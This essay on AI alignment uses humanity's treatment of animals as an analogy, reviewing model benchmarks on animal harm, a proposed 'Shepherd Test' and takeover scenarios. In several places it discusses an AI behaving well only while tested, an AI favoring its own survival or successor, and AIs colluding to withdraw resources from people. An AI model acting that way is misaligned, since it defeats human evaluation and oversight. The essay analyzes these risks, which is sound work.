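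*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes that people, as the stronger party at first, raise an AI as parents raise a child, aligning it early on and gradually loosening control as it matures. Parents can safely do this because most children grow up with ordinary human feelings and none becomes vastly more capable than everyone else. An AI might not develop those feelings, and it might become vastly more capable than people.

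A mother's care is also partial. Parents who adore their children feed them factory-farmed chicken, and an AI devoted to people might run the farms. In the Los Angeles Times article *The real AI nightmare*, Brian Kateman, who campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, warns that an AI that did what humans want would extend this cruelty. He quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who would welcome a benevolent AI that people didn't control, even if it sometimes put the interests of animals or AIs above those of people. An impartial AI would probably be much better for chickens, but people who want to be safe have reason to prefer Hinton's partial mother.

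### If ants had made humans

People can try to choose an AI's goals, whereas no animal had any say in what humans came to want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks how much good that choice would do if the AI were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He supposes that ants had somehow solved the technical problem of aligning humans with ant interests, and writes seven short memoirs by the resulting humans.

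| What the humans may do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | Nobody studies disease, and an epidemic destroys many colonies |
| Whatever brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies in order to spear them |
| Study the world in their spare time, but act only as before | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it |
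| Only give the ants information | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Use what they know, but only in ways that ants would recognize | They lead sick ants away, but may not use a fungicide, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill and other sacred things unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, which never leave Earth |
| Whatever ants would want if they understood what humans know | A council argues over theories and sends some ants traveling at nearly the speed of light |

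Conitzer concludes that tight instructions waste most of what the humans could do, while loose ones allow things the ants could neither foresee nor understand. But the outcomes are not equally bad. Of the first five memoirs, only the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than if they had never had helpers, since fungus would kill ants without humans too. People could reasonably accept the waste if the choice were between a limited AI and a disastrous one.

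People are also better placed than ants. They can understand infection when someone explains it, and can give general instructions such as "ask us before doing anything irreversible". Conitzer accepts that people could still usefully weigh in on decisions if superintelligent AI were only somewhat beyond them. But he doubts the gap would stay that small, and points out that even physicists struggle to form an intuitive picture of quantum physics.

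Conitzer thinks that much depends on whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligent AI might find them more reliably than people can. But people might not like the answer. He asks whether they would accept it if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

### What AI models have learned about animals

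Today's language models learn from human writing, which includes both pleas to treat animals better and excuses for using them. In *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI*, Ghose, Tse and colleagues (2024) put 24 kinds of question about 17 animals to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which answered from eight points of view. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it considered the animal's perspective. Answers from the standpoint of public opinion averaged 92 for dogs, 57 for chickens, 45 for pigs and 23 for shrimp. The models had learned how people rank animals, though this doesn't show they would act on that ranking. GPT-4 was also grading its own answers, and Ghose and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

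In two 2026 tests, researchers gave models a task and observed their behavior. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 of its 208 units of fuel. One briefing listed crops, teamwork and an undefined "morality" as the basis for the model's score. The other left out morality. Each model worked 30 shifts under each briefing. The table shows the share of encounters in which each of the eight models with comparable results drove over the animal.

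| Model | Briefing mentions morality | Briefing leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Hitting a rock damaged the tractor, and all nine models avoided almost every rock, so they understood the controls. Six of the eight spared most animals when the briefing mentioned morality, but none did when it didn't. The reminder worked less well when the briefing also included four points on how the tractor works. Claude Sonnet 5 went from driving over about 3% of animals to 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 4% to 39%.

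Some models, like humans, spared animals less often when doing so took more resources. Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used 8. All nine models also drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues think the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. An earlier study found that models were more likely to write justifications for harming farmed animals than for harming other animals. What a model writes may therefore be a poor guide to what it does, just as people who vote for better farms still buy cheap pork.

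In the other test, *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. In each of 13 destinations, the closest match to the request involved using animals, such as a bullfight in Seville. A model booking at random would have avoided such outings 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 19%. All ten avoided them more often, by 17 to 77 percentage points, when their instructions said they worked for a company that cared about people, animals and places.

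Random booking is a harsh standard, because any agent trying to please the customer would lean toward the closest match. Nobody has tested human travel agents on the same requests. The differences between outings are more informative. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but camel rides in Morocco only 2%. They tended to avoid an activity more often when animal welfare made up a larger share of the public discussion about it (a rank correlation of 0.58). With only 13 outings this is weak evidence, but it suggests that models pick up the objections people already make and seldom extend them to new cases.

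Neither test is much evidence of how an AI far stronger than people would behave. In both, people wrote the instructions and could switch the model off, and the animals existed only as text. In the tractor game, the models that thought the most were not the most merciful, so there is no trend to extend to smarter systems. A more capable AI might also recognize a test and behave well only while it lasted, which Hinton calls the "Volkswagen effect" after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests. Both tests also concerned animals, and neither put a strong AI in charge of a weaker one.

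### The Shepherd Test

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes testing how a strong AI treats weaker agents. In its example, a capable household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet that needs charging. The main robot earns rewards only for how well the household runs. Testers would watch whether it helped, controlled or sacrificed the others, and ask it to justify what it did. The researchers have not run the test.

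Their Shepherd Test gives the AI four scores between 0 and 1:

- how far it uses the weaker agents for its own goals
- how far it controls them
- how much it cares for them without direct benefit to itself
- how much priority it gives to its own survival

An AI has to reach a threshold on every score to pass. The thresholds for use, control and self-preservation are well above 0.5, while the threshold for care is somewhere within a limited range. This gives odd results with invented thresholds and scores.

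| | Use | Control | Care | Self-preservation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | |
| Farmer who tends animals well and sends them to slaughter | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Pass |
| Farmer who neglects them | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Fail |
| Mother of the kind Hinton wants | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Fail |

An AI that cared completely for people and never used them would fail Bouneffouf and colleagues' test, while a conscientious livestock farmer would pass. They expect an AI that passes to avoid "domesticating" humans, but their scoring demands high control. They call moral justification crucial but don't score it, and in any case humans have produced many justifications for factory farming.

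The scoring makes more sense as a way to detect a dangerous AI. Bouneffouf and colleagues call the threshold "potentially dangerous", but they also suggest certifying AIs as "Shepherd-compliant", which would be a mistake with these scores. The household experiment would still be worth running if testers treated high use and high control as warnings.

### What an AI would need from the world

Humans keep chickens and pigs for food. An AI wouldn't need meat, eggs or milk, and might not need human work for long, so people would be less likely to be treated like farmed animals.

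An AI would need electricity, metals and places to put its machines. Solar panels turn about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches them into electricity, while crops store around 1% or less of it as food. An AI that wanted more energy could therefore gain a lot by putting panels on farmland, though it could also use deserts or, eventually, space. Gorillas are the closest animal comparison, because people wanted their forest for other things. But people could interfere more than gorillas did, by trying to switch the AI off or by building a rival.

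### Rivalry and dissent among AIs

If several AIs competed, one that spent resources on people might fall behind, like the farmer who gives pigs more room. Suppose two AIs start at the same size and can each double in size every year by reinvesting everything they produce. If one sets aside a tenth of its output for people, it grows 90% a year and is only about 60% as large as its rival after ten years. If it sets aside 1%, it is still about 95% as large.

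Competition would therefore matter most if sparing people took a lot of resources. The burden would be greatest early on, when the AIs had only Earth's resources to use. AIs might escape competitive pressure more easily than farmers did if they could check one another's code and make agreements that none could break. But they could also agree to stop devoting any resources to people.

Humans have disagreed about how to treat animals, and dissenters won many of the protections that exist. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, expects superintelligent AIs to disagree even more among themselves, with the best kinder than people can imagine and the worst crueler than people can imagine. He also suggests that an AI might treat people well in the hope that its own, stronger successor would treat it well. He acknowledges having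 no empirical evidence for either idea. An AI that could design its successor could protect itself more directly through that design than by setting a good example.

The tractor test gives slight support to the first idea, since different companies' models behaved very differently under the same instructions. But copies of one model may share blind spots, so a million copies could produce fewer dissenters than a small town. Hinton hopes that caring AIs would protect people from rogue ones. They would need power as well as sympathy to do so, and human advocates for animals mostly won once protection required little sacrifice.

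### Hopeful and grim readings

In *Gentleness and the Artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares two people who sought out wild animals. The filmmaker Craig Foster patiently befriended an octopus. Timothy Treadwell lived among grizzly bears in Alaska for 13 summers until one killed him. Carlsmith wants people to approach AIs with some of Foster's gentleness while remembering what happened to Treadwell. He also points out that AIs, unlike bears, will understand people very well. This gives some hope, because AIs trained on human writing may come to share some human values. But understanding doesn't guarantee kindness, since people understand a good deal about pigs and still treat them badly.

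Yudkowsky and Soares expect much worse. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs can do human work without human feelings, just as chess programs win without any drive to win. Even an AI that valued interesting things would find more interesting uses for the matter and energy that people need. If it kept people as relics, it might preserve only their brains or a digital record. The likeliest way they can think of for people to survive is that distant aliens buy a copy of that record and run the people in it in a kind of digital zoo.

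The chess comparison fits today's language models poorly, because they learn from people's words and, in the tractor test, often reasoned about what a moral agent would do. Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger argument when they say that a superintelligent AI would have to value everything people need, in the right way. Some current models stop sparing many animals after reading four points about tractor controls, and a similar lapse in an AI that people couldn't switch off might be impossible to correct.
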